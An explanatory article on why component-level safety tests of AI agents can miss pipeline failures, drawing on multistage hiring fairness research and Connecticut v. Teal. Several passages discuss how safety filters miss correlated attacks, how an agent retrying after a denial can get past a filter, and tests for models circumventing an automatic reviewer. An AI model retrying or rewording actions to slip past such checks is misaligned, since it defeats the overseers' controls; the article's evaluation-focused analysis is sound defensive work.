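# Why component-level evaluations can miss failures of multistage AI agent pipelines

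## What the parts of an AI agent are and how each is tested

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking things up, running code, sending messages or moving money. It chooses its own next step instead of following a fixed script. Companies use agents for programming, customer support and office work, and are starting to use them for payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, lists six agent-payment protocols that are deployed or emerging.

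An agent has several parts, often from different suppliers, and developers commonly test those parts separately. A refusal score for the model or an error rate for a safety filter may then be most of the evidence about the finished product. But an agent can fail even when every part has passed its own tests.

### One payment, step by step

Take an invented agent that pays a small company's bills. An employee types: "Pay the Harlow Print invoice that came in this morning."

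The request goes first to the scaffold, the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory, steps and sub-tasks. It builds one long text from the company's standing instructions ("pay only approved suppliers"), the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and the new request. The scaffold then passes this text to the base model.

The base model is the trained language model alone, which can only receive a prompt and return text. In this case the text contains a request to use a tool, meaning a function the agent can call to act or fetch information. The scaffold detects the request, runs an email search, adds the retrieved invoice ($840, with an account number) to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model returns a call to the transfer tool, with a recipient, an amount and a memo.

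Before any money moves, the call goes to a filter, an automatic check that can stop an input, an output or a proposed action. Some filters apply a list of rules, such as whether the recipient is on the approved list and whether the amount is under $1,000. Others use a judge, a language model that gives a verdict on another system's output or action. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), for instance, used a language model to run three checks before every tool call. If the filter allows the transfer, the scaffold runs the tool, the bank reports success, and the model confirms the payment to the employee. If the filter denies it, the denial can go back to the model, which may try something else.

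*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides the same cycle into five steps: observe the environment, retrieve from memory, propose an action, validate it, and execute it. The loop then repeats with the updated environment and memory. On long jobs, the history becomes too long for the model to take in. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual remedy. The scaffold first drops stale tool results and then has a language model summarise the rest, so the base model may eventually be working from a summary of the invoice rather than the original.

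Sources use different terms for the parts of an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the software that connects the tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* counts the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach) as a separate part, and argues that behaviour depends on all the parts together. A configuration is a particular combination of base model, scaffold, tools, filters and settings, so changing the model or rewording the standing instructions produces a different configuration.

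### What each part's test measures

Testers evaluate the base model by sending it prompts and grading the text it returns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports that 94.67% of responses did not facilitate the harm when the model had no standing instructions. A model that refused everything would score 100% on that test, so Anthropic also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and the rate was 0%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two models, because the prompts behind them differ in subject and in how much pressure they put on the model to comply.

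A scaffold is harder to test alone because it does very little without a model. Programmers can check its code like any other code, but to learn how it affects an agent, they have to change the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed. *ClawSafety* (2026) ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scaffolds. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common scaffold components (planning instructions, tool use, working memory, structured reasoning and self-review). Such a test measures the difference between runs, and the result holds for that scaffold with that model.

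Tools are tested in two ways. The first is ordinary software testing, which checks, for example, that the transfer function sends $840 to the account it was given and rejects a negative amount. The second checks whether the model picks the right tool and fills in the right details. Souza and Machado (2026), in *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents*, suggest measuring this by tool-selection accuracy, and *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark, T-Eval, that marks each step against a reference sequence, so a high mark means the agent took the route the test's author expected. Anthropic found strict versions of this brittle, since agents regularly find valid routes that nobody had planned for. Neither kind of test checks whether the company owed Harlow Print any money.

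Developers test a filter by running it on labelled cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 1,119 proposed agent actions and ran them through a layer of 174 text-matching rules and four judges. The miss rate is the share of cases the filter should stop but lets through, here out of 560. Developers often quote recall instead, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases the filter should allow but stops, here out of 379 other cases.

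A filter's miss rate depends on the cases used to test it. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a collection that its developers had already used to patch the rules, and 52.9% in an outside collection covering areas the rules did not target. The rate also depends on how referrals to a human are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer, and these are hard to count as catches unless a reviewer is there to deal with them.

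### Testing one part and testing the whole

A component evaluation tests one part of an agent on inputs chosen for that test. An end-to-end evaluation tests a whole configuration and is scored on what the system finally does. The scaffold experiments fall between the two, because testing the scaffold, which is only one part, requires running the entire agent.

Anthropic separates an agent's transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent, one check uses the transcript to verify that the agent confirmed the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. Another checks that the refund was processed and the ticket resolved.

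The nearest real relative of the invented bill-payer comes from Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*. Members of the public, competing for prize money, wrote 4,371 attacks on a payment agent in a simulated bank. Uchibeke replayed them on 14 models, with and without a rule-based check between the model's transfer call and the transfer itself, and kept five events apart:

- the model requested a payment
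- the payment succeeded
- the check allowed or denied it
- the recipient was on the approved list
- money went to a recipient the policy did not permit

At the three policy levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models alone made 28,521 successful payments in 76,842 runs. Only 140 of those payments went to a forbidden recipient, so counting every payment made under attack as a failure would greatly overstate how often the models failed. With the check in place, there were 25,370 successful payments in 69,297 runs, and none went to a forbidden recipient.

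That zero is less impressive than it looks, because Uchibeke's company makes the check, and the check enforces the same rule that the test scores. The result mostly shows that the rule was written correctly and that nothing bypassed it. A payment made to an approved supplier because of a forged receipt would count as permitted, and Uchibeke states that a permitted payment may not be legitimate. Still, the test scored where the money went, which refusal scores can't measure.

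Studies of what agents can accomplish already tend to evaluate the whole system. Souza and Machado cite an analysis in which over 66% of studies relied almost exclusively on overall accuracy or success rates, and they complain that such scores do not show which part failed. Safety tests, however, often evaluate one part separately. For example, Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests on the model without the additional safeguards used in production.

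### From passing parts to a passing system

Evaluators would like to be able to infer that a system is acceptable because each of its parts passed its test. One base model may end up in thousands of products, and each product can be configured in many ways. Five optional scaffold components give 32 configurations for a single model and 448 for fourteen models, not counting the choice of filter. If evaluators could calculate a system's result from its parts' scores, they wouldn't need to test most of these configurations.

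Multiplication is the usual way of combining them. Suppose that 10,000 harmful requests reach the bill-paying agent. In its own test the base model declined 90% of harmful requests, so it should decline 9,000 of these and turn 1,000 into proposed payments. In its own test the filter caught 90% of harmful payments, so it should stop 900 of the 1,000. That leaves 100:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 100

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that, if the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. This is the arithmetic behind defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking several imperfect protections. The product shrinks quickly as layers are added. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten reduce the chance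 of total failure to one in ten billion. For two real filters with miss rates of 13.4% and 10.5%, Yang calculates a predicted combined miss rate of about 1.4%.

False alarms combine differently, because a legitimate payment fails if either part stops it. If the model wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate payments and the filter wrongly blocks 2%, the same kind of calculation predicts 298 failures in 10,000, nearly the sum of the two rates.

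The share of harmful requests that gets through is exactly the share the model goes along with, times the share of those that the filter then misses. The filter's own test instead measured its miss rate on whatever cases the testers had collected. Unless the components' misses can be assumed independent, their separate miss rates show only that the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lowest single one, which *SAGE* (2026) proves in general form. So even if both 90% figures hold for these 10,000 requests, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 could get through, and the number will be 100 only if four conditions are met.

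For a part's test results to carry over to the working agent, the part has to receive inputs like those in its test. The filter's test probably included plenty of crude fraud, but in the working agent the model declines most of it before it reaches the filter. The filter also receives a recipient, an amount and a memo, whereas a test might have used the employee's original words.

The misses have to be independent, meaning that the filter is just as likely to miss a request whether or not the model went along with it. But a well-forged invoice could easily get past both. *SAGE* calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", on the grounds that layers that share training data or an underlying model fail together.

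Testing the parts separately assumes that they don't change one another's behaviour. The model that scored 94.67% in Anthropic's test scored 99.53% on the company's claude.ai product, where it runs with a set of standing instructions. Per 10,000 harmful requests, that means 47 bad responses instead of 533. The surrounding text helped here, but it might also hurt. At one level of Uchibeke's test, the prompt told the model to call the transfer tool and promised that a guard would intercept the call. A quarter of the model-alone runs contained a payment request, although the policy allowed no payments. The test's design cannot show how much of that was due to the promise, but a refusal rate measured without such a prompt would be a poor guide to how often the model requests payments with one.

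Finally, the property being tested has to be one that a single part can have on its own. A rule that each payment must be under $1,000 can be checked one payment at a time, but a limit of $5,000 a month to any supplier applies to a series of payments. A filter that looks at one call at a time could enforce the first rule perfectly and still let through ten payments of $900 to one supplier in a month. Multiplying miss rates can't estimate the risk of this failure, because the filter has no per-call miss rate for the monthly limit. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that a single tool call may look harmless while the full sequence is unsafe.

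### The older version of the problem

Employers used this structure long before AI agents existed. A large employer might screen application forms, give a test to those who remain, and interview the best scorers. Personnel psychologists call each stage a hurdle, because candidates must pass it to reach the next. They assess a hurdle for validity, meaning how well its score predicts what it is meant to predict (usually job performance), and for fairness, often by comparing different groups' pass rates. Decades of research have shown that good results at every hurdle do not establish that the whole process is valid and fair.

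The analogy is inexact in one important way. A hurdle can remove applicants but can't change them or add new ones, whereas the stages of an agent rewrite what they pass on. For example, the scaffold shortens the history, and the model turns a sentence into a transfer call. If a summary garbles an account number, an innocent request can lead to a harmful payment that was not among the 10,000 at the start.

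An agent can also respond to a denial by trying again with a slightly different call. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, at least one of five attempts would succeed 41% of the time. OpenAI tests for this behaviour directly, in runs that begin just after an automatic reviewer has denied an action. A model fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a poor configuration to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer in these runs.

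## Hiring in stages: when fair steps do not make a fair process

Employers check a hiring stage for differences between groups by comparing selection rates, the share of each group's entrants who pass the stage. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group. If 40 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants pass a test, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

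In the United States, the usual threshold for this number is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, which the Supreme Court quoted in a 1982 opinion, agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio under 0.80 doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer can still defend the test by showing that it measures skills the job requires.

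### Small shortfalls multiply

A ratio of 0.85 satisfies the four-fifths rule. Suppose a process has three stages, and at each one the comparison group passes at 0.85 times the reference group's rate. Start with 1,000 people in each group and let the reference group pass at 50% every time, so that its numbers fall to 500, then 250, then 125. The other group passes at 42.5% and falls to 425, then about 181, then about 77. The overall ratio is 77 / 125, which is what multiplying the three stage ratios gives:

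0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61

Every stage satisfies the rule, but the whole process misses it by a wide margin. For the overall ratio to be 0.80, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.93 with three equal stages, or about 0.96 with five.

This calculation, unlike multiplying the bill-paying agent's miss rates, does not assume independence, because each stage's rates are based only on the people who reached that stage. It is therefore exact for any series of pass-or-fail checks, including an agent's. If a model and two filters each pass legitimate Spanish requests at 90% of the rate for English ones, counting only the requests that reach them, Spanish requests will succeed about 73% as often as English ones.

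### A three-stage process, calculated

Hiring tools differ a lot in the size of the gap they produce between two groups, so the stage ratios are rarely equal. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection*, developed a method for predicting the results of a planned process. Researchers had previously made these predictions by simulating random applicants. Their simulations covered at most two stages and gave slightly different results on each run.

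The method's inputs are how well each test predicts job performance, how strongly the tests correlate with one another, how far apart the groups' average scores are, and what share of applicants each group makes up. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve in each group, and that the groups have different averages but the same spread and correlations. It first solves for the cut-off at each stage that leaves the intended number of applicants. It then calculates what share of each group clears all the cut-offs so far, and how well the remaining applicants would perform on the job on average.

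In the main example, 70% of applicants are White, 20% Black and 10% Asian. The employer screens first on biodata (a scored questionnaire about a person's background) and keeps 60% of applicants. It then uses a cognitive ability test and a measure of conscientiousness to cut the pool to 30% of the original applicants. Finally, it selects 10% through a structured interview, in which everyone gets the same questions. The inputs came from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies.

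| Stage | Applicants left | Black–White ratio at this stage | Black–White ratio so far | Asian–White ratio at this stage | Asian–White ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodata | 60% | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Cognitive ability and conscientiousness | 30% | 0.432 | 0.344 | 1.137 | 0.977 |
| Structured interview | 10% | 0.930 | 0.320 | 0.854 | 0.834 |

The last line means that, with 1,000 applicants, the employer would hire about 83 of the 700 White applicants and 8 of the 200 Black applicants. Most of the gap arises at the second stage, because the average scores of Black and White applicants differ by one standard deviation on the cognitive test, compared with 0.33 for biodata and 0.23 for the interview.

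Someone who audited only the interview would find a Black–White ratio of 0.930 and have no reason to worry. That ratio is correct for the interview but a poor guide to the whole process, which has already lost most of its Black applicants by then. Shortfalls don't always build up across stages. The second stage favours Asian applicants over White applicants, which partly offsets the Asian applicants' shortfall from the other two stages.

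The interview's ratio of 0.930 depends on which applicants reach it. The Black–White difference in interview scores is 0.23 standard deviations among all applicants, but 0.063 among those who pass the first two stages. A rough calculation from the same inputs gives a ratio of about 0.77 if the interview alone were used to select the top third of all applicants. It would therefore fail the four-fifths rule as a first stage, even though it passes comfortably as a third stage with the same pass rate.

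### The same two tests in a different order

De Corte and colleagues next asked what happens when an employer swaps two stages, the cognitive test and the structured interview. The two predict performance of job tasks equally well (each correlates with it at 0.30), but the gap between White and Black applicants' average scores is much larger on one than on the other. They modeled an employer hiring 200 people from a pool of 1,000 applicants, 80% White and 20% Black. They measured quality as the average performance of those hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant, and assumed that a cognitive test costs $35 per person and an interview $100.

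| First stage | Second stage | Black–White ratio | Quality of those hired | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test, 45% pass | Interview, 45% pass | 0.310 | 0.525 | $79,721 |
| Interview, 45% pass | Cognitive test, 45% pass | 0.265 | 0.528 | $115,653 |
| Cognitive test, 33% pass | Interview, 67% pass | 0.251 | 0.527 | $68,333 |
| Interview, 33% pass | Cognitive test, 67% pass | 0.332 | 0.521 | $111,667 |

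In the first two rows, the tests are the same and equally strict, and the hires are of almost the same quality. Reversing the order of the tests still lowers the ratio from 0.310 to 0.265. Saving the test with the large gap for last makes things worse for Black applicants here, though an employer might expect it to help them.

This happens because the first test changes who takes the second. Black applicants who pass a demanding cognitive test are further above their own group's average than the White applicants who pass it. People who do well on that test also tend to do somewhat better in interviews, so the interview gap among those who pass shrinks from 0.230 standard deviations to 0.057. Screening on the interview first reduces the cognitive gap much less, from 1.000 to 0.963.

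This isn't a general rule for designing a process. In the last two rows, most rejections happen in the first stage, and putting the cognitive test there lowers the ratio because the test with the larger gap is then also the stricter one. If the two tests are uncorrelated and equally strict, order makes no difference. De Corte and colleagues examined many other arrangements to find widely applicable rules, but ended up recommending that employers calculate each process separately.

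The effect also depends on quotas. Each stage here keeps a fixed share of whoever is left, so moving a test changes the score a person needs to pass it. With fixed pass marks, the same people would pass both tests in either order. A filter that blocks everything above a set risk score works like a fixed pass mark, so swapping two such filters wouldn't change what gets through. A review team that can check only the 50 most suspicious cases a day works like a quota, so the order could matter there.

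All of these figures are calculated, not taken from records of actual hiring, and they leave out applicants who withdraw or turn down an offer. The exact ratios are quite uncertain. De Corte and colleagues redrew the inputs 10,000 times within plausible ranges, using a version of the process with a conscientiousness test in the middle. With the cognitive test first, the middle 90% of ratios ran from 0.195 to 0.510. Putting the interview first gave a higher ratio than putting the cognitive test first in only 0.2% of the draws, so the ranking of the two orders was much less uncertain than the ratios themselves.

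### When fairness at each stage does carry over

It would be easy to conclude that fairness at the stages never guarantees fairness overall. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, proved that under one strict definition it does. They start from demographic parity, which requires two groups to have equal selection rates, and extend it to several stages in three ways:

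- **Local fairness, first version:** at every stage, the groups pass at equal rates among those who reached that stage.
- **Local fairness, second version:** after every stage, equal shares of each group's original applicants remain.
- **Global fairness:** equal shares of each group's original applicants remain at the end, whatever happened on the way.

The proof is short. For either group, the chance of surviving two stages is

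P(pass both) = P(pass first) × P(pass second, given passed first)

If both terms on the right are equal across the groups, so is the left side. The converse also holds. If equal shares of each group remain after the first stage and again after the second, dividing the second share by the first gives equal pass rates at the second stage. Repeating this for each later stage shows that the two versions of local fairness are the same condition, and that a process which meets it is globally fair. Every stage then has an adverse impact ratio of exactly 1, so the product of the ratios is also 1.

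The reverse inference fails. A process can be globally fair with a ratio of 0.5 at one stage and 2 at the next.

Emelianov and colleagues proved the same result for equal opportunity, which compares selection rates only among people who deserve to be selected. The conditions for the result are easy to break, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to certify a process stage by stage.

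### What breaks the guarantee

One reason fair steps may not make a fair process is that a fairness standard can tolerate some disparity at each step. The four-fifths rule accepts any stage ratio of at least 0.80, so disparities can accumulate across stages, and the total disparity allowed grows with every stage an employer adds.

The guarantee also fails if the employer tests each stage separately on the original pool. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and each of two tests passes 50 people from each group when everyone takes it. In group A, the same 50 people pass both tests. In group B, 25 people pass both, 25 pass only the first, and 25 pass only the second. Used in sequence, the tests select 50 people from group A and 25 from group B, so group B's selection rate is 0.5 times group A's, although the two groups had equal pass rates when the employer checked each test separately.

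Giving one test by itself to the original pool is easy to confuse with the second version of local fairness, which also uses that pool. The second version counts how many of the original applicants have passed every stage up to a given one, so it reflects the overlap between the tests, which a single test given alone cannot show. A component evaluation of an agent's filter has the same limitation, because it runs the filter without the model that comes before it.

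Stages can also use different standards for who is qualified. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017) studied an interview decision followed by a hiring decision, using a version of equal opportunity that lets an employer favour one group by a chosen factor. They found that the factors from the two stages multiply. In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs, and the same share of each group can do the job. If the employer makes minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview and then treats the interviewees equally, minority applicants fill an average of 0.5 jobs. The result is the same if the employer treats the groups equally for interviews and applies the factor of three when hiring. If the employer favours minority applicants for interviews but cancels that advantage when hiring, the average falls to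 0.2 jobs, in line with their 10% share of the applicants.

The multiplication works only if both stages judge people by the final standard, which is whether they can do the job. But the people who choose interviewees may look for good CVs, and some capable applicants have poor CVs because nobody showed them how to write one. Bower and colleagues point out that the overall guarantee can then fail, and a small invented example shows how large the failure can be.

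Suppose each group has 100 applicants who can do the job. In group A, 80 of them have a good CV, and in group B, 40 do. The screening stage passes everyone with a good CV and nobody else, so by its own standard it treats the groups identically. The interviewers then hire half of the capable people they see from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | 100 | 100 |
| Have a good CV and get an interview | 80 | 40 |
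| Hired | 40 | 20 |

Each stage meets equal opportunity exactly, but a capable applicant from group B still has half the chance of one from group A. To find this, the employer would have to check how the screening stage affects people who can do the job, evaluating it against the final outcome instead of the stage's own target. When different companies supply the stages, it may be nobody's job to check this.

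Later stages can only partly make up for unfairness in an earlier one. Bower and colleagues note that if only one or two people from a minority group get interviews, the employer can hire no more than that from the group, however much the final stage favors them.

Individual fairness, unlike definitions that compare groups, requires a decision procedure to treat similar people similarly. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that procedures which meet this standard in isolation can form a system that doesn't, and that careful design can combine seemingly unfair parts into a fair system. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) then examined processes where people drop out along the way and later decisions depend on who else remains. One of its examples is a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer.

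Suppose two equally able candidates have the same chance of being hired, but the company always puts one on a team of stars and the other on a team of beginners. Promoting the best performer seems fair within any single team, but only the second candidate ever gets promoted. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan showed that this kind of unfairness can be arbitrarily large with just two stages, rather than building up gradually as tolerances do. Their remedy requires some coordination between the designs of the stages, so checking each stage against its own standard isn't enough.

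### The cost of requiring fairness at every stage

Exact parity at every stage does guarantee parity overall, so an employer could insist on it. Emelianov and colleagues calculated how much this would reduce the precision of the selection, meaning the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices. They divided the best precision achievable when only the final selection has to be fair by the best achievable when every stage has to be. This ratio is the price of local fairness, and a value of 1 means that the stricter rule does not reduce the best achievable precision.

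They used three public datasets: income records for 48,842 people, records of criminal defendants, and German credit applications. They reduced each person to six yes-or-no features, revealing some at the first stage and the rest at the second. They tried many combinations of features and first-stage sizes, selecting 30% of people at the end.

The price reached 1.6 in some cases. If 80 of every 100 people selected were good choices under the final-stage rule, only 50 would be good choices under the stricter one. Emelianov and colleagues describe this as a 60% loss of precision, but a ratio of 1.6 means a loss of 37.5%. In one income example, with sex as the protected attribute, the price was about 1.3. The researchers proved that the price cannot exceed 3.33 for a process that selects 30% of people.

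The first stage uses only some of each person's features, so forcing it to pass equal shares can mean rejecting good candidates. A rule that applies only at the end lets the first stage pass unequal shares and the second stage correct the imbalance.

But when Emelianov and colleagues required fairness only at the end, the groups' first-stage pass rates sometimes differed by as much as 60 percentage points. The final figures would be equal, so they would not show this gap.

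Both problems depended heavily on when the protected attribute became visible. If it was visible from the start, requiring fairness at every stage usually reduced selection quality only slightly. If it was hidden at the first stage, a process required to be fair only at the end was usually close to fair throughout. An employer could therefore often keep most of the selection quality and most of the fairness at each stage. In some cases where the attribute appeared at the second stage, however, the loss of quality and the first-stage gap were both large.

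These figures assume an idealised decision-maker who knows exactly how likely each type of person is to be a good choice. None of the datasets records a real multistage hiring process, and 1.6 is the top of the range. The figures show that the loss can be substantial, but an actual employer's loss could be anywhere between nothing and the upper bound.

### *Connecticut v. Teal*: a good total and an unfair step

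In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered whether an acceptable overall result excuses an unfair stage. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent supervisors, they first had to pass a written exam, and all four failed. They sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, arguing that the exam disproportionately excluded Black candidates and had not been shown to relate to the job.

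Connecticut had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to lessen the exam's effect on Black candidates, whose average score was 6.7 percentage points below that of White candidates. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, 26 of 48 Black candidates passed, compared with 206 of 259 White candidates.

About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the candidates who had passed, 11 of them Black and 35 White. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, though Connecticut disputed that description.

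| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the exam | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The exam clearly failed the four-fifths rule, but the later choices more than reversed its effect. Connecticut argued that this favourable "bottom line" was a complete defence. The trial court agreed, the appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court ruled against the state five to four.

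Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on Title VII's ban on practices that deprive "any individual" of job opportunities. The four employees lost the chance to compete when they failed the exam, and the promotion of other Black candidates did not restore that chance. Brennan also rejected the state's appeal to the Uniform Guidelines, under which federal agencies would not usually act against one component of a process if the whole process showed no adverse impact. That policy covered only which cases the agencies would bring, so individuals could still sue.

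The Court held that the exam's results were enough to establish an initial case of discrimination, and that the state could not rebut it by pointing to the overall results of the process. The Court did not rule that the exam was illegal, and Connecticut could still win by showing that it measured skills related to a supervisor's work.

Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused two kinds of claim. In a claim of discriminatory treatment, an employee shows that the employer treated him or her differently because of race. In a claim of disparate impact, the evidence is about the group. If a selection process rejects an unusually large share of a group, a court can infer that a rejected member of that group was a victim of the process. Teal and her colleagues had relied on group figures from the exam, so Powell thought the state should be allowed to reply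 with group figures for the whole process. In his view, if the whole process had no disparate impact on the group, there was no basis for the inference about the individual.

Powell also expected the decision to backfire. An employer could drop the separate pass mark and count exam scores toward a single overall decision, which courts would judge only by its final result. Connecticut could have promoted substantially fewer Black candidates that way without liability for disparate impact.

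Both sides in the case accepted that the exam had a ratio of 0.68 and the process a ratio of 1.70, but they disagreed about which ratio should decide the legal question. Powell's argument is strong for detecting whether a process disadvantages a group, but much weaker if the concern is a person shut out by one faulty stage, because that person never reaches the later stages. Agent pipelines raise a similar choice, since a good overall success rate is little help to a customer if one badly designed filter always blocks their legitimate payments.

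### The Uniform Guidelines in late 2026

The US government is abandoning the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the widely known four-fifths rule. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. According to OPM, the federal government's personnel office, the Justice Department reasoned that the guidelines encourage employers to take race into account by threatening them with liability for disparate impact.

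OPM then issued an interim rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The rule took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures, and the rule has little direct effect on private employers.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, matters more to private employers. National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. By autumn the commission had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It does not appear to have published a final rescission by early December 2026. The EEOC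 has said its action would not change how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

Withdrawing the Guidelines would not overturn *Teal*, because the Court based that decision on the text of Title VII and found nothing in the Guidelines that would have helped Connecticut. Changing the rule would take a new Supreme Court decision or an act of Congress.

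## Why a stage performs differently once earlier stages have acted

In De Corte and colleagues' calculations, the gap between White and Black applicants' interview scores shrank once earlier tests had screened out some applicants. A test that predicts job performance well among all applicants also usually predicts it less well among people who have already passed another test. Agent pipelines have the same problem, and their stages also rewrite what they pass on, so a later stage may work from an earlier stage's mistake.

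### Range restriction

Psychologists usually express a test's validity as the correlation between scores and later job performance, which is 0 if scores don't predict performance at all and 1 if they predict it perfectly. If a test has a validity of 0.50 among all applicants and an employer hires the top-scoring half, the correlation among those hired will be only about 0.33.

This happens because the hires' scores are closer together than the applicants' scores were. An extra point on the test still goes with the same average gain in performance. But everything the test doesn't measure, such as motivation or a good manager, varies as much as before, so the test explains less of the difference between one hire and another. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of the hires' test scores divided by that of all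 applicants' scores, then

correlation among hires = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the top half of a bell curve, u is 0.60 and the correlation is 0.30 / 0.92 = 0.33. For the top tenth, u is 0.41 and the correlation falls to 0.23. An employer who looked only at current staff might drop the test as nearly useless, even though the correlation is low largely because the employer used the test to select so strictly.

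A test can also lose validity when a different test has screened the applicants. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.50 with job performance and with each other. If the employer keeps the top half on one test, the other test's correlation with performance falls to about 0.41 among the applicants who remain. The same may happen to an agent's filter if the model has already declined the most blatant fraud.

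### Correcting for several hurdles

After one round of selection, an employer who knows how widely all the applicants' scores varied can reverse the formula to recover the 0.50. Mendoza, Bard and colleagues (2004) extended the correction to several rounds in *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs*. They showed that two hurdles distort every correlation among the survivors, including the one between the two tests. An equation that predicts performance from both tests still holds, but one that uses only the second test does not, because selection has changed the correlation between the tests.

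Their correction treats rejected applicants as people with missing data. Everyone has a score on the first test, those who passed it have a score on the second, and only those hired have a performance rating. An analyst can use data from the people who took both tests to learn how the second score depends on the first, then estimate the second score for everyone else. Data from the people hired show how performance depends on both scores, so the analyst can estimate the missing ratings too. One version alternates between filling the gaps and recalculating the correlations until the values stop changing. Another, multiple imputation, fills each gap many times with slightly different plausible values and averages the results. The variation among those results helps show how uncertain the answer is.

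Mendoza and colleagues tried this on 300 simulated applicants from a population in which every correlation was 0.50. They kept the best 200 on the first test, then the best 100 of those on the second. Among the final 100, the tests correlated with performance at only about 0.23 and 0.26. Multiple imputation with 20 sets of filled-in values raised the estimates to 0.40 and 0.45, with standard errors of about 0.1. Ten sets gave only about 0.30 and 0.35. This was a single random sample, so the size of the improvement could easily differ in another.

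The correction also needs a record of every factor that affected who dropped out. If managers sometimes rejected people on an unrecorded hunch, the filled-in values could be biased. Few employers would consider advancing people they had rejected, but agent developers have the simpler option of sending rejected cases to the next stage in a simulation to see what happens.

### How a valid second test can make hiring worse

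*Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) showed that adding a second test that predicts job performance can make a hiring process less valid than the first test alone, if the employer uses the tests as separate hurdles or simply adds up the scores. Research on the value of a second test had generally assumed that employers weight the scores optimally, which they often don't do in practice.

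An invented example shows how this can happen. An employer has two uncorrelated tests, one with a validity of 0.50 and the other with a validity of 0.20, and wants to hire a quarter of the applicants. The table gives the average performance of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Method | Average performance of hires |
|---|---|
| Stronger test alone, top quarter | 0.64 |
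| Both tests as hurdles, half pass each | 0.56 |
| Sum of both scores with equal weights, top quarter | 0.63 |
| Sum of both scores with the best weights, top quarter | 0.68 |

The hurdles do worst because the employer still has to fill the same number of jobs. Since the weak test will reject some applicants, the employer has to pass the top half on the strong test instead of the top quarter. This lowers average performance by 0.24, and selecting on the weak test raises it by only 0.16. If the weak second test rejected only the bottom tenth, average performance would be 0.643, slightly higher than the 0.636 from the strong test alone.

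Equal weighting fails for a different reason, which is that it gives the weak test as much influence as the strong one. For two tests with validities r₁ and r₂ and a correlation of r₁₂ between them, the validity of the plain sum is

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

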